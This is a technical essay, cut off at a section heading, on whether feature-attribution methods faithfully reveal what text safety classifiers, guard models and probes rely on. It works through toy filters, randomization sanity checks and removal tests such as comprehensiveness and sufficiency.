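# Do feature attributions faithfully show what safety classifiers rely on?

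## Safety classifiers, feature attributions and the meaning of faithfulness

A safety classifier is a model that labels text or images as harmful or harmless. Websites run them on comments, and AI companies run them on users' prompts and chatbots' answers, blocking or escalating whatever is labelled harmful. A feature attribution is a score for each part of an input, meant to measure how much that part contributed to the model's output. For text, the parts are tokens, which are the words and word fragments a language model splits its input into. Software usually displays the scores as a heatmap, with the highest-scoring words in the strongest colour.

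People use these heatmaps to find out why a classifier flagged something. *MUTEX* (2026), which presents a detector of toxic passages in Urdu, offers them to content moderators as a basis for decisions. *Read the Scene, Not the Script* (2025) uses attribution scores to find which part of a prompt drives a language model's safety decisions. Both uses assume that the scores are faithful, meaning that they match what drives the output. Nobody can check that assumption by looking at the heatmap. The first step in checking it is to identify the number that the scores explain.

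### Three kinds of text classifier and the number each one produces

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) surveys defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a language model into giving harmful answers. It divides these defences into rule-based, model-based and LLM-based ones, which may act before the language model gets the prompt, during its computation or after its answer. Some filters, such as lists of banned words, need no attribution because their rules already show what they rely on. Learned classifiers are opaque, and most of those that handle text are fine-tuned encoders, guard models or probes.

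An encoder such as Google's BERT is a fairly small language model that converts a text into vectors. Developers fine-tune it by adding an output layer and training the whole on labelled examples. Many toxicity filters for online comments work this way: Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, trained BERT on Wikipedia comments, 9% of them toxic. The raw output for the toxic class is a single number f(x), called a logit, and the sigmoid function σ turns it into a probability:

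p(toxic | x) = σ(f(x)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of one half. For an encoder, the logit is the natural number to explain.

A guard model is a language model trained to judge whether a prompt or another model's answer is harmful, and it typically writes its verdict as a word. *SEALGuard* (2025) describes how a guard model for Southeast Asian languages does this. The network produces a final vector for each position in the text. A linear layer converts that vector into a logit for each of the 152,064 tokens in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The model then writes the most probable token, and the first token it writes, "safe" or "unsafe", is its decision.

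*ShieldGemma* (2024), the report on a family of guard models from Google, gives a formula for turning such a word into a probability. These models answer Yes or No to the question whether a text violates a stated policy. With the settings from the report's experiments, the formula is

p(violation) = e^LL(Yes) / (e^LL(Yes) + e^LL(No))

where LL is the log-likelihood of the token. Dividing top and bottom by e^LL(Yes) turns this into σ(LL(Yes) − LL(No)). The softmax subtracts the same normalising term from both log-likelihoods, so their difference equals the difference between the two logits. For a guard model, then, the counterpart of the encoder's single logit is the logit of "unsafe" minus the logit of "safe".

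Explaining the logit of "unsafe" alone would mix up what favors "unsafe" over the other answer with what raises both logits, such as the instruction to reply with one of two words. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, found the same problem with GPT-2, an early general-purpose language model. Ordinary attributions for why the model continued "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking" usually put most weight on the word just before the gap, but "dog" stood out when they asked why it chose "barking" instead of "crying". Recent work on verdict tokens follows this approach. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) explains the logit difference between "Evaluation" and "Deployment" at the last position of the prompt. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*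 (2026) adds up the probabilities of all tokens that count as HIGH, does the same for LOW, and explains the logarithm of the ratio.

That second version helps when a guard model has more than two labels. The models in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) choose between safe, controversial and unsafe. Strict mode counts controversial text as unsafe, so the number to explain is the log-odds of unsafe or controversial against safe. Loose mode counts it as safe, so the number is the log-odds of unsafe against the other two labels. A heatmap for one mode therefore doesn't explain a verdict in the other. The report also describes a streaming variant with a classification layer at every token, where the number to explain is a class logit, as with an encoder.

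A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the activations of a larger language model, the internal numbers which that model computes anyway while it processes a prompt. This makes probes very cheap. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe work that informed Google's use of probes to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest version is linear. If xⱼ is the activation vector at token j, taken from a middle layer, and w is a vector of learned weights, the score of a prompt with n tokens is

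f = (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ

The probe adds a constant b to f, applies the sigmoid and flags the prompt if the result exceeds a threshold. The number to explain is f + b.

By the middle of the network, the vector at position j already contains information from earlier words, so the term w·xⱼ can't be read directly as an attribution for word j. The term may be high, for example, at a full stop that ends a harmful sentence. Attributing the probe's output to the words themselves requires following the gradient back through the lower layers of the large model. Some of the better probes that Kramár and colleagues tested take the maximum over tokens instead of the mean, and the gradient of a maximum runs only through the positions that attain it.

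### From gradients to word scores

Let F be the number to explain. A model represents each token i as an embedding xᵢ, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The gradient ∇ᵢF is a vector of the same length, and each entry gives the rate at which F changes as the matching entry of xᵢ changes. The plain-gradient attribution reduces this vector to one score by taking its length:

plain gradient: ‖∇ᵢF‖

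*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes gradients as local approximations of feature coefficients, the weights a linear model would have if it imitated the network near one input. A score based on the gradient's length is never negative, so it cannot distinguish a word that pushes towards "harmful" from one that pushes towards "harmless". The gradient also measures the effect of a tiny change to a word's embedding, which does not generally produce another word.

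Gradient×input restores the sign by taking the dot product of the gradient and the embedding:

gradient×input: ∇ᵢF · xᵢ

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes this method as a first-order estimate of how much the output would change if the input became zero. It takes the slope at the actual input and extends it in a straight line to zero. If F curves between the input and zero, the estimate can be badly wrong. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) points out that the method therefore uses the all-zero input as a hidden comparison point.

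Integrated Gradients makes the comparison point explicit. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a baseline x′, a neutral input such as all-zero embeddings, and move in a straight line to the real input x. They average the gradient along the way and multiply by the distance travelled:

Integrated Gradients: (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∇ᵢF(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

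Here α is the fraction of the path covered from x′ to x. In practice, software replaces the integral with an average over 20 to 300 points. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. If a guard model's logit difference is 6 on a prompt and −2 on the baseline, the token scores must sum to 8. The choice of baseline can change the scores substantially, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that models generating text from left to right never learn to treat any token as missing input.

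For a linear model F(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ·xᵢ + c, gradient×input and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline both give token i an attribution of wᵢ·xᵢ, which is also how much F falls when token i is set to zero. The methods give different results on real classifiers only because those classifiers are nonlinear and words interact.

Bending also explains why it matters whether F is a logit or a probability. The gradient of a probability p equals the gradient of its logit times p(1 − p). At any one input, that factor is the same for every word, so it doesn't change the ranking of words. But p changes along the path that Integrated Gradients follows, so the ranking that method produces may change. Bastings and colleagues found that in BERT and in an older recurrent network, switching between logits and probabilities made a noticeable difference only for Integrated Gradients.

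A guard model's input contains the policy and instructions as well as the text under review, and attribution methods score all of these tokens. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* zeroes out the gradients of its instruction tokens, and the clinical study leaves template tokens out of its heatmaps but keeps them in the computation. This makes the heatmaps readable, but with Integrated Gradients the remaining scores no longer sum to the difference between the model's outputs on the input and the baseline, as completeness requires. The exception is when the baseline keeps the instructions in place, because their tokens then score zero anyway.

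Researchers usually compare gradient methods with three others. LIME masks or deletes random subsets of words, runs the classifier on each altered copy and fits a linear model to the results. The linear model's coefficients become the words' scores. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory. A word's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which the words could be added to the input. Each extra word doubles the number of model runs needed for exact values, so software approximates them. Attention weights are the proportions in which a transformer, the architecture behind BERT and current language models, mixes information from different tokens. Reading them off takes little computation, but *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) warns that they do not directly measure a token's causal influence on the output.

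### A filter with two redundant cues

A toy filter shows how far these scores can diverge when nothing has gone wrong. Suppose the filter looks for two cues, a and b, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent, and outputs

f(a, b) = min(1, a + b)

where 1 means harmful. Either cue is enough, and the second adds nothing. A comment with two insults might be such a case. The input contains both cues, (1, 1), and the baseline contains neither, (0, 0). Shrikumar and colleagues used a small network with this behaviour to show where gradients break down.

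At (1, 1), the sum a + b is 2, which is above the cap of 1, so lowering either a or b to 0.99 leaves the output at 1. The output's slope with respect to each cue is therefore 0, and both the plain gradient and gradient×input give each cue a score of 0.

For Integrated Gradients, the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) passes through the points (α, α), where the output is min(1, 2α). The slope with respect to a is 1 until α = 0.5, where the output stops rising, and 0 after that. The average slope is 0.5 and the change in a is 1, so the score for a is 0.5. The calculation for b is identical. The two scores sum to 1, which is f(1, 1) − f(0, 0), as completeness requires. The same result follows without the integral, because Sundararajan and colleagues prove that their method gives equal scores to inputs that play the same role and have the same values, and two equal scores that sum to 1 must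 both be 0.5.

Removing either cue alone leaves the output at 1, because f(0, 1) = f(1, 0) = 1. Removing both lowers it to 0.

SHAP gives the same values as Integrated Gradients here. Whichever cue is added first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0, so each averages 0.5 over the two orders. LIME gives each cue a value between 0 and 0.5, depending on how much weight it puts on the copy with both cues masked, because the output falls only on that copy.

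All of these numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The gradient measures the effect of weakening a cue very slightly. Integrated Gradients divides the total rise from the baseline between the cues. Deletion measures the effect of removing one cue while the other stays. A user who wants to know whether removing one insult would get the comment through needs the deletion result, and a score of 0.5 would mislead them.

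The problem is worse when the filter is unknown, as it is in practice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) works through the opposite case, f(a, b) = a·b, where the output is 1 only if both cues are present. The table adds a third filter in which each cue contributes half. For all three filters, the input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0).

| Filter | Gradient×input (a, b) | Integrated Gradients (a, b) | Fall in output after deleting one cue |
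|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, a + b): either cue is enough | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| (a + b)/2: each cue adds half | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a·b: both cues necessary | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |

Integrated Gradients produces the same heatmap for three filters that respond differently when a cue is removed. Gradient×input matches the deletion column in these examples, but it doesn't always match the effect of deletion. Sundararajan and colleagues give a counterexample, the one-input function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2, gradient×input is 0, but setting x to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0.

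This is arithmetic, so it holds for both a 2017 image network and a current guard model. How often it matters depends on how often real inputs contain redundant evidence. Harmful prompts probably contain a lot of it, because someone asking for help with a crime tends to use several words that each suggest harm.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and reliance

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what drives the model's output, while plausibility is how well it matches the reasons people expect. An explanation can have either without the other. Bastings and colleagues acknowledge that plausible highlights may be useful in their own right, for instance to speed up text annotation. But a developer looking for faults needs faithful highlights, because a fault is often something nobody expected.

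They illustrate the difficulty with a BERT classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. For one sentence, the plain gradient gave the word "eastwood" the highest score, gradient×input and LIME gave it the lowest, and Integrated Gradients placed it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the model had tied certain names to certain ratings would find evidence for or against this, depending on the method. Choosing the heatmap that looks most sensible would select for plausibility.

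Tests of attribution methods can have the same flaw. Yin and Neubig scored explanations partly by whether they picked out the words that should matter grammatically, such as the noun that a pronoun refers to. That measures faithfulness only if the model uses grammar the way linguists describe. If it chooses the right pronoun some other way, a faithful explanation would score badly.

A definition of what "actually drives the output" must not depend on an attribution method. Under the usual, interventional definition, a classifier relies on a cue in a given input if changing only that cue changes its verdict. The share of verdicts that flip across a set of inputs measures how strong the reliance is. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) applies a similar standard to long conversations, counting how often an intervention turns an unsafe case into a safe one.

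Sarpong and Commey make the same distinction between attributions and causal effects. Most attribution methods, including all those based on gradients, compute quantities relative to a chosen reference, and these can be interpreted causally only under assumptions that authors rarely state. Causal questions are hard to answer in medicine or economics because the experiments are expensive or impossible, but anyone with access to a classifier can do the experiment by editing the text and running the model again.

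Attributions are useful because a prompt can be edited in too many ways to test them all. A 200-word prompt allows 200 single-word deletions and 19,900 two-word deletions, not counting replacements or insertions, while a gradient takes one backward pass. As Yin and Neubig describe the trade-off, erasing a word measures the change directly, while gradients approximate it with less computation. On this view, attributions produce a shortlist of words that may matter, and interventions then test whether they do.

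The interventional definition must be applied carefully when cues are redundant. In the toy filter, the verdict on (1, 1) relies on the pair of cues but not on a or b alone, while the verdict on (1, 0) relies on a. Reliance therefore depends on the input and the set of changes considered, and a test that only deletes single words will miss some of it. Adding cue b to a harmless text, which changes the input from (0, 0) to (0, 1), reveals the reliance.

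Attributions explain a classifier's score, but users experience its verdict, which also depends on a threshold. If a filter blocks every text that scores above 0.5, and deleting a word lowers a text's score from 0.99 to 0.70, the text is still blocked. The word influenced the score, but the verdict did not depend on it.

Keeping everything else fixed is the hardest part with text. The Qwen3Guard developers trained the model on pairs such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake" so that it would not associate an innocent verb like "make" with danger. But the pair is a flawed test of what the classifier has learned about the word "bomb", because the swap removes the word and the harm together. A classifier that understands the request and one that matches a keyword would both change their verdict. To distinguish them, a test has to keep the word and remove the harm, as in "How to make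 a bath bomb", or keep the harm and avoid the word.

This is why a heatmap that highlights a harm word can look right and still mislead. Suppose the heatmap for "How to make a bomb" shows "bomb" in deep red. The score may be unfaithful, because another part of the prompt, perhaps "How to make", would have triggered the verdict without it. Or the score may be faithful, but the reader wrongly concludes that the classifier recognises a dangerous request, when it responds to "bomb" wherever the word occurs and will also block a prompt about bath bombs. In either case, moderators see the word they would have chosen themselves, so they have less reason to investigate than if the heatmap had surprised them.

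Mathematical guarantees do not remove this risk. *MUTEX* uses Integrated Gradients with a baseline such as all-zero embeddings. It cites two of the properties that Sundararajan and colleagues proved for the method, and on that basis recommends its heatmaps to moderators as "mathematically sound". These properties hold even in the two-cue example, where a moderator would be wrong to take 0.5 to mean that removing the word would matter. Wang, Zhang and colleagues say such axioms are desirable but may not be enough to make an explanation meaningful.

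*Read the Scene, Not the Script* uses attributions to explain why a training method works. It computes gradient×input scores for several versions of a chat model and finds that only one version, trained to reason about the consequences of a request, gives the question itself much higher scores than the surrounding background. It presents this focus as a key reason the training works. That may be right, but the scores are slopes at particular inputs. Direct evidence would come from rewriting the background while leaving the question unchanged, and counting how often each version changes its decision.

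There is evidence that current safety classifiers rely partly on keywords. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests on four families of language models. On the paper's own prompts, which were designed to defeat keyword matching, the probes clearly did better than a baseline that used only the words. Much of that advantage disappeared on an independent set, and the probes flagged between 29% and 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful. The paper concludes that the probes rely only partly on something beyond the words of a prompt.

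## Randomization tests of attribution methods

A heatmap of a safety classifier's verdicts may highlight keywords because the classifier relies on them, or because the attribution method gives high scores to unusual words no matter what the classifier has learned. Randomization tests help to distinguish these cases by randomizing the classifier's weights and checking whether the heatmap changes. If it stays the same, it didn't depend on what the classifier had learned.

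Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two randomization tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and ran them only on image classifiers. A saliency map is a heatmap over the pixels of an image.

### Scrambled weights and shuffled labels

The weight test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers. Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights layer by layer, working from the output towards the input until the whole network was random, and computed new maps after each step. In a separate version, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others intact. For photographs, they used the image classifier Inception v3, which took 17 steps to randomize completely. They also tested small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

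The label test trains a new network on the same images with the labels shuffled. The network can still exceed 95% accuracy on its training images by memorising them, but it does no better than guessing on new images. A map that explains how images relate to their correct labels should therefore change. For example, if an explanation of diagnoses from CT scans stayed the same after the network was retrained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it would not depend on how the scans relate to the real diagnoses.

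Both tests require a measure of how similar two maps are. Adebayo and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how two maps rank the pixels, and computed it with and without the signs of the scores. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two images, and a measure that compares the directions of edges. Real maps compared with random noise scored close to 0 on all of these measures.

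Signs matter a great deal here, as an invented example with four words shows:

| Classifier | tell | me | about | anthrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Scrambled | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −1.8 |

Both rows rank the words identically by absolute value, so the rank correlation is 1, and a single-colour heatmap would look almost the same for both classifiers. The correlation between the signed values is −0.4 because "anthrax" changes from the strongest evidence of harm to the strongest evidence against it.

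The results for gradient×input and Integrated Gradients split the same way. Of the methods in the table, GradCAM computes a coarse map from the last convolutional layer, and Guided Backpropagation modifies the plain gradient by discarding negative values on the way back through the network.

| Method | After scrambling the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
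| GradCAM | Map changes | Map changes |
| Gradient×input, Integrated Gradients | Outline of the object remains, signs become unrelated | Outline remains, many signs change |
| Guided Backpropagation | No change | Map still covers most of the digit |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the plain gradient and GradCAM pass the randomization tests, while Guided Backpropagation and its hybrid with GradCAM fail. They also applied Guided Backpropagation to a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays. The maps from the trained network and from one with completely random weights were virtually indistinguishable.

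### Edge detectors and their equivalent in text

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness in an image. It uses no training data or classifier, yet Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looks strikingly similar to some saliency maps. A photograph of a bird usually shows one object against a plain background, so an edge detector outlines the bird, and someone who expects the classifier to rely on the bird will find that outline convincing as an explanation.

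"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" shows how a network can produce a gradient map that highlights edges without having learned anything. Its example is a network that slides a 3×3 filter over an image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. For a given filter, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby filter results are above zero. Across a uniform patch of sky, that pattern is the same everywhere, so the gradient is too. At an edge the pattern changes, so the edge shows up in the map even if the filter's weights are random.

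Another reason Gradient×input and Integrated Gradients maps show outlines is that both methods multiply by the input. With an all-black baseline, black pixels score zero whatever the model's weights. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied images by random numbers instead of gradients, the objects were still visible.

The equivalent in text would be a score that follows a property of the word itself, such as its rarity or the length of its embedding, which are related. Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, found that the squared length of a word's embedding reflects how much the word reveals about the words around it, and common words such as "the" reveal little. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) measured the length of the vectors that BERT's attention layers mix together and found a correlation of 0.75 with the word's frequency rank,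 so rarer words tend to have longer vectors. The correlation for the attention weights themselves was only 0.06.

Suppose scrambling turns every entry of the gradient into an independent random number with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The gradient×input score of token i, which is the dot product ∇ᵢF · xᵢ, then has mean 0 and standard deviation s‖xᵢ‖. Its sign is random, but its typical size is proportional to the length of the token's embedding. A heatmap that ignores signs would therefore still favour tokens with long embeddings, on average. The effect should be weaker than in images such as handwritten digits, where most pixels are zero, because embeddings differ in length but are not mostly zero.

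On at least one model, embedding length even beat two real attribution methods, although it does not depend on the classifier's decision. Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar (2024), in *NormXLogit*, ranked words by embedding length alone, deleted the top-ranked ones and measured how far the probability of the predicted label fell. On Meta's language model Llama 2, fine-tuned to classify film reviews, the average fall was 0.299 for embedding length, 0.236 for gradient×input, 0.220 for Integrated Gradients and 0.256 for words in random order. On BERT, the two gradient methods did better, with falls of 0.339 and 0.367 against 0.311 for embedding length. The label test would reveal that embedding length ignores the decision, since two classifiers with the same embeddings would get identical maps.

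Scrambled language models also retain a lot of information about individual words. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) studied sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many separate features. In many settings, features from trained and scrambled models received similar automatic interpretability ratings. But the features from scrambled models tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens and, unlike those from trained models, did not become more abstract in higher layers. This shows that an explanation of a language model can look sensible even if it does not depend on the model's training, though the study did not test word attributions.

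### Objections to the original results

The dispute began before the main paper, with a 2018 workshop paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, which reported that random and trained networks produce similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly's reply, *A Note about* (2018), traced the result for Integrated Gradients to two choices in the analysis. The workshop paper had dropped the signs of the attributions, and it had counted black pixels, which make up nearly 80% of a typical handwritten digit image and always score zero with a black baseline. Shared zeros inflate rank correlation, which exceeds 0.8 for two lists that have zeros in the same half of their entries and random positive numbers in the rest.

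With signs restored, the correlation fell to 0. Without signs but with the black pixels excluded, it levelled off at around 0.4. Sundararajan and Taly got the same value by multiplying one image by two sets of random numbers, so multiplying by the input accounts for the remaining correlation. They argued only that this test had not shown Integrated Gradients to be untrustworthy. Their point also applies to text: if the baseline for a guard model keeps the instructions, the instruction tokens always score zero, and including them would make unrelated heatmaps look alike, as the black pixels did.

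Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the choice of images. When a picture contains a single centred digit, the correct map highlights the digit, and a random network's map may highlight it too because the picture contains nothing else. Similar maps are then little evidence about the attribution method. They built tasks in which the correct map would look different. In one, they deleted the bottom half of 50% of the digits and trained a network to recognise the incomplete ones. In another, they added shapes to digits and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. In a third, they placed two photographs side by side, and only one determined the label.

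On these tasks, Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks, and both highlighted the right object in the tasks with several objects. The evidence is limited to example maps for these two methods, but it shows that Guided Backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. Yona and Greenfeld inferred that the test may be too weak to distinguish between methods, since both passed once the task was fair.

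Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found problems with both the scrambling and the similarity measures. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of two maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is 0 and the whole factor is close to 0. The test counts low similarity as success, so a method that produced fresh noise for every model would get an excellent score. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which means that the plain gradient may do well partly because it is noisy.

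Scrambling the weights from the top down also leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to part of an image, the layers above can't either, and a faithful map should leave that part blank both before and after the upper layers are scrambled. Large activations tend to keep their influence too. By Binder and colleagues' formula, if some activations are at least ten times as large as an equal number of others, the smaller ones have only about a 3% chance of outweighing them under random weights.

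Skip connections also complicate these tests because they copy a layer's input past the layer unchanged. In a 34-layer image network with skip connections, scrambling a single layer left the outputs strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should hardly change. Transformers have skip connections around every attention and feed-forward block, so this problem would arise in guard models too.

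Binder and colleagues were also puzzled by Guided Backpropagation. It did badly when they scrambled weights, but it clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient×input and Integrated Gradients when they covered high-scoring parts of images and measured the effect on the prediction. They advise using randomization only as a yes-or-no test of whether the map depends on the model. That seems right, because how much the map changes depends on the noise, the architecture and the images as well as the attribution method.

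Two revised tests do not change this picture much. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reduced noise by averaging each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the image. This made gradient methods look worse and narrowed the largest gap in SSIM between methods from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. Their other version drops similarity measures. It scrambles the whole network and computes how much more disordered the map becomes:

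(entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

Guided Backpropagation now ranked above the plain gradient, reversing the order from 2018. But no method was best across all the image models, and in some settings random scores ranked above real methods, so this measure is unreliable for ranking too. Every tested method changed to some degree, so all of them passed the yes-or-no test.

Researchers still use the original procedure. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) scrambled the last three feed-forward layers of an image network and found that one of its own methods gave almost exactly the same maps as before, with a rank correlation of about 1.00. The paper cites Binder and colleagues' criticisms of the test and treats it as one diagnostic among several.

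### Results for text classifiers

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, ran both tests on a BERT model that labels film review sentences as positive or negative. They scrambled the model from the classification layer downwards, with ten random trials per layer, and compared word scores from Integrated Gradients using cosine similarity, which is 1 for scores in the same proportions and 0 for unrelated ones. The median similarity was close to 0 after scrambling, and shuffled labels also produced clearly different heatmaps. On the image model Inception v3, however, the input multiplier kept much of the picture's structure visible.

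They attribute the difference to how software computes word scores. An image has a score for each pixel value, but a word's score is a sum over the hundreds of numbers in its embedding. Positive and negative terms in that sum cancel, so little of the input's own pattern remains. This is consistent with the calculation above, in which the sign becomes random.

The result is encouraging for toxicity filters built on BERT, which have the same architecture and a similar task. But the main comparison used only one sentence, with ten more in an appendix. The study also used signed scores, so it does not show that unsigned heatmaps would pass. Guard models are larger, process text from left to right, and output their verdicts as tokens from a vocabulary of many thousands. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published either test on a guard model.

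### How to run the tests on a guard model

Randomization tests can also be run on a guard model. The steps below combine the original design with the corrections, for a model that answers "safe" or "unsafe". The same steps apply to a toxicity filter, using its single logit.

1. Choose the number to explain, which here is the logit of "unsafe" minus the logit of "safe", along with an attribution method and a baseline. Keep all of them the same for every copy of the model, even if a scrambled copy would answer with some unrelated token.

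2. Collect harmful and harmless texts. Yona and Greenfeld's objection suggests including texts in which the harmful part is not the only thing that stands out. A request for a poison recipe could sit inside a long question about medieval taxation that is full of rare words. A map that merely follows rarity would then look wrong.

3. Make scrambled copies. Heap and colleagues drew new weights with the same mean and variance as the originals, which keeps the scale of each layer realistic. They scrambled some copies completely and kept the trained embeddings in others. Comparing the two would show how much of a heatmap comes from the embeddings alone. Several copies of each type are necessary, because one random draw may be unusual.

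4. Check that the scrambling worked. Across the texts, the new logit differences should be unrelated to the old ones. If they still correlate, the heatmaps should stay partly similar as well. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, offer a more precise check. They measure how far apart two models' activations are on a text, and then test whether the explanations are further apart when the activations are.

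5. Compare the word scores before and after, with and without signs, leaving out the instructions and any token that matches the baseline. Then compare two scrambled copies with each other. If their unsigned maps correlate at 0.4, a correlation of 0.4 between the trained model and a scrambled one probably comes from the text and the method.

6. Check for rarity directly. *TAME* (2026) faced this problem when scoring the tokens in fine-tuning data by their contribution to a language model's later misbehaviour. Its scores had a correlation of 0.68 with how unpredictable each token was. It therefore sorted tokens into five bands of predictability, and found that in a Llama model the type of word it had identified was overrepresented among high scorers in every band, typically by a factor of 1.86. The same sorting would show whether harm words score highly compared with equally rare harmless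 words.

7. Fine-tune the same starting model on shuffled safety labels until it has memorised them, and compare heatmaps again. The language model from before the safety training makes a useful extra comparison, much as Yona and Greenfeld included an image network that they had not trained on the task. Both copies still understand language, so heatmaps that match the guard model's would reflect general language knowledge and not what it learned about harm.

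The label test takes the most compute but is probably the most informative for a guard model. Scrambling all the weights erases what the model learned about English as well as what it learned about harm, so a heatmap could change for either reason.

### What a pass establishes

If a method passes, its maps depend on the model. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats the weight test as a necessary condition that even the simplest explanation method should satisfy. Sarpong and Commey add that a method can pass both tests and still be uninformative. Random noise generated from the model's weights would pass, since new weights would give new noise.

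A small change in processing can also determine whether a method passes the randomization tests. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) made gradient×input pass by comparing the gradients for all labels and setting some pixel scores to zero. This may have improved the maps, as the paper suggests, but passing the tests is not evidence that the remaining scores are accurate.

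The larger limitation is that the tests compare a working model with one broken by randomization. An auditor usually wants to tell two working guard models apart, such as a classifier that recognises a request for bomb-making instructions and one that reacts to "bomb" in any sentence. Integrated Gradients gave identical heatmaps for the three toy filters in the previous section, although deleting a cue affected each filter differently. Randomizing any filter's weights would almost certainly change its heatmap, so the method would pass the test even though it cannot tell the filters apart. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* calls for subtler and less disruptive tests, and planting a known cue in the training data is one way to build them.

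## Removal tests, from deleting words to retraining

Unlike a randomization test, which compares a working classifier with a broken one, a removal test changes the text and leaves the classifier alone. The tester deletes or masks the highest-scoring words and measures how much the output changes. If the classifier relies on those words, removing them should change the output more than removing other words. The papers on two recent safety classifiers, LEG and ToxiTrace, rely on this test to argue that the classifiers' highlights are faithful.

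### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined the two scores that most removal tests on text now use. ERASER is a benchmark of seven datasets in which annotators marked the passages that support each label. Let p(x) be the probability that a classifier gives to its original verdict on text x, and let r be the highlighted words:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

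sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

High comprehensiveness means that the classifier loses much of its confidence without the highlighted words. Low sufficiency means that those words alone are enough to keep it confident. Suppose a guard model gives "Tell me how to rob a bank tonight" a probability of 0.96 of being unsafe. With invented numbers, a good and a bad explanation might compare like this:

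| Highlighted words | Probability without them | Probability from them alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rob, bank | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| tell, tonight | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

Attribution methods give every word a score, so the tester has to decide how many words to remove. DeYoung and colleagues either removed as many as the annotators had marked on average in that dataset, or averaged the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. They also ran the test with random word scores as a control. For a BERT-based model that labels film reviews as positive or negative, the averaged results were:

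| Method | Agreement with annotators | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Plain gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention agreed best with the annotators but had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three real methods, so the most plausible method was the least faithful by that measure. LIME did best on both removal scores, but it has an advantage because it computes its word scores by masking words. The plain gradient's lead over random scores depended on the dataset. Its sufficiency was far better than theirs on film reviews, but almost the same (0.472 against 0.487) when the model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

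Both measures can mislead even when the classifier handles incomplete text well. If a comment contains two insults and either is enough to get it flagged, as in the two-cue filter, an attribution that highlights only one of them has a comprehensiveness of 0. Because the scores use probabilities, they can also hide large changes in a confident classifier's output. If removing a word lowers a guard model's logit difference from 8 to 4, the probability falls only from 0.9997 to 0.982, which gives a comprehensiveness of about 0.02.

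### Texts with holes

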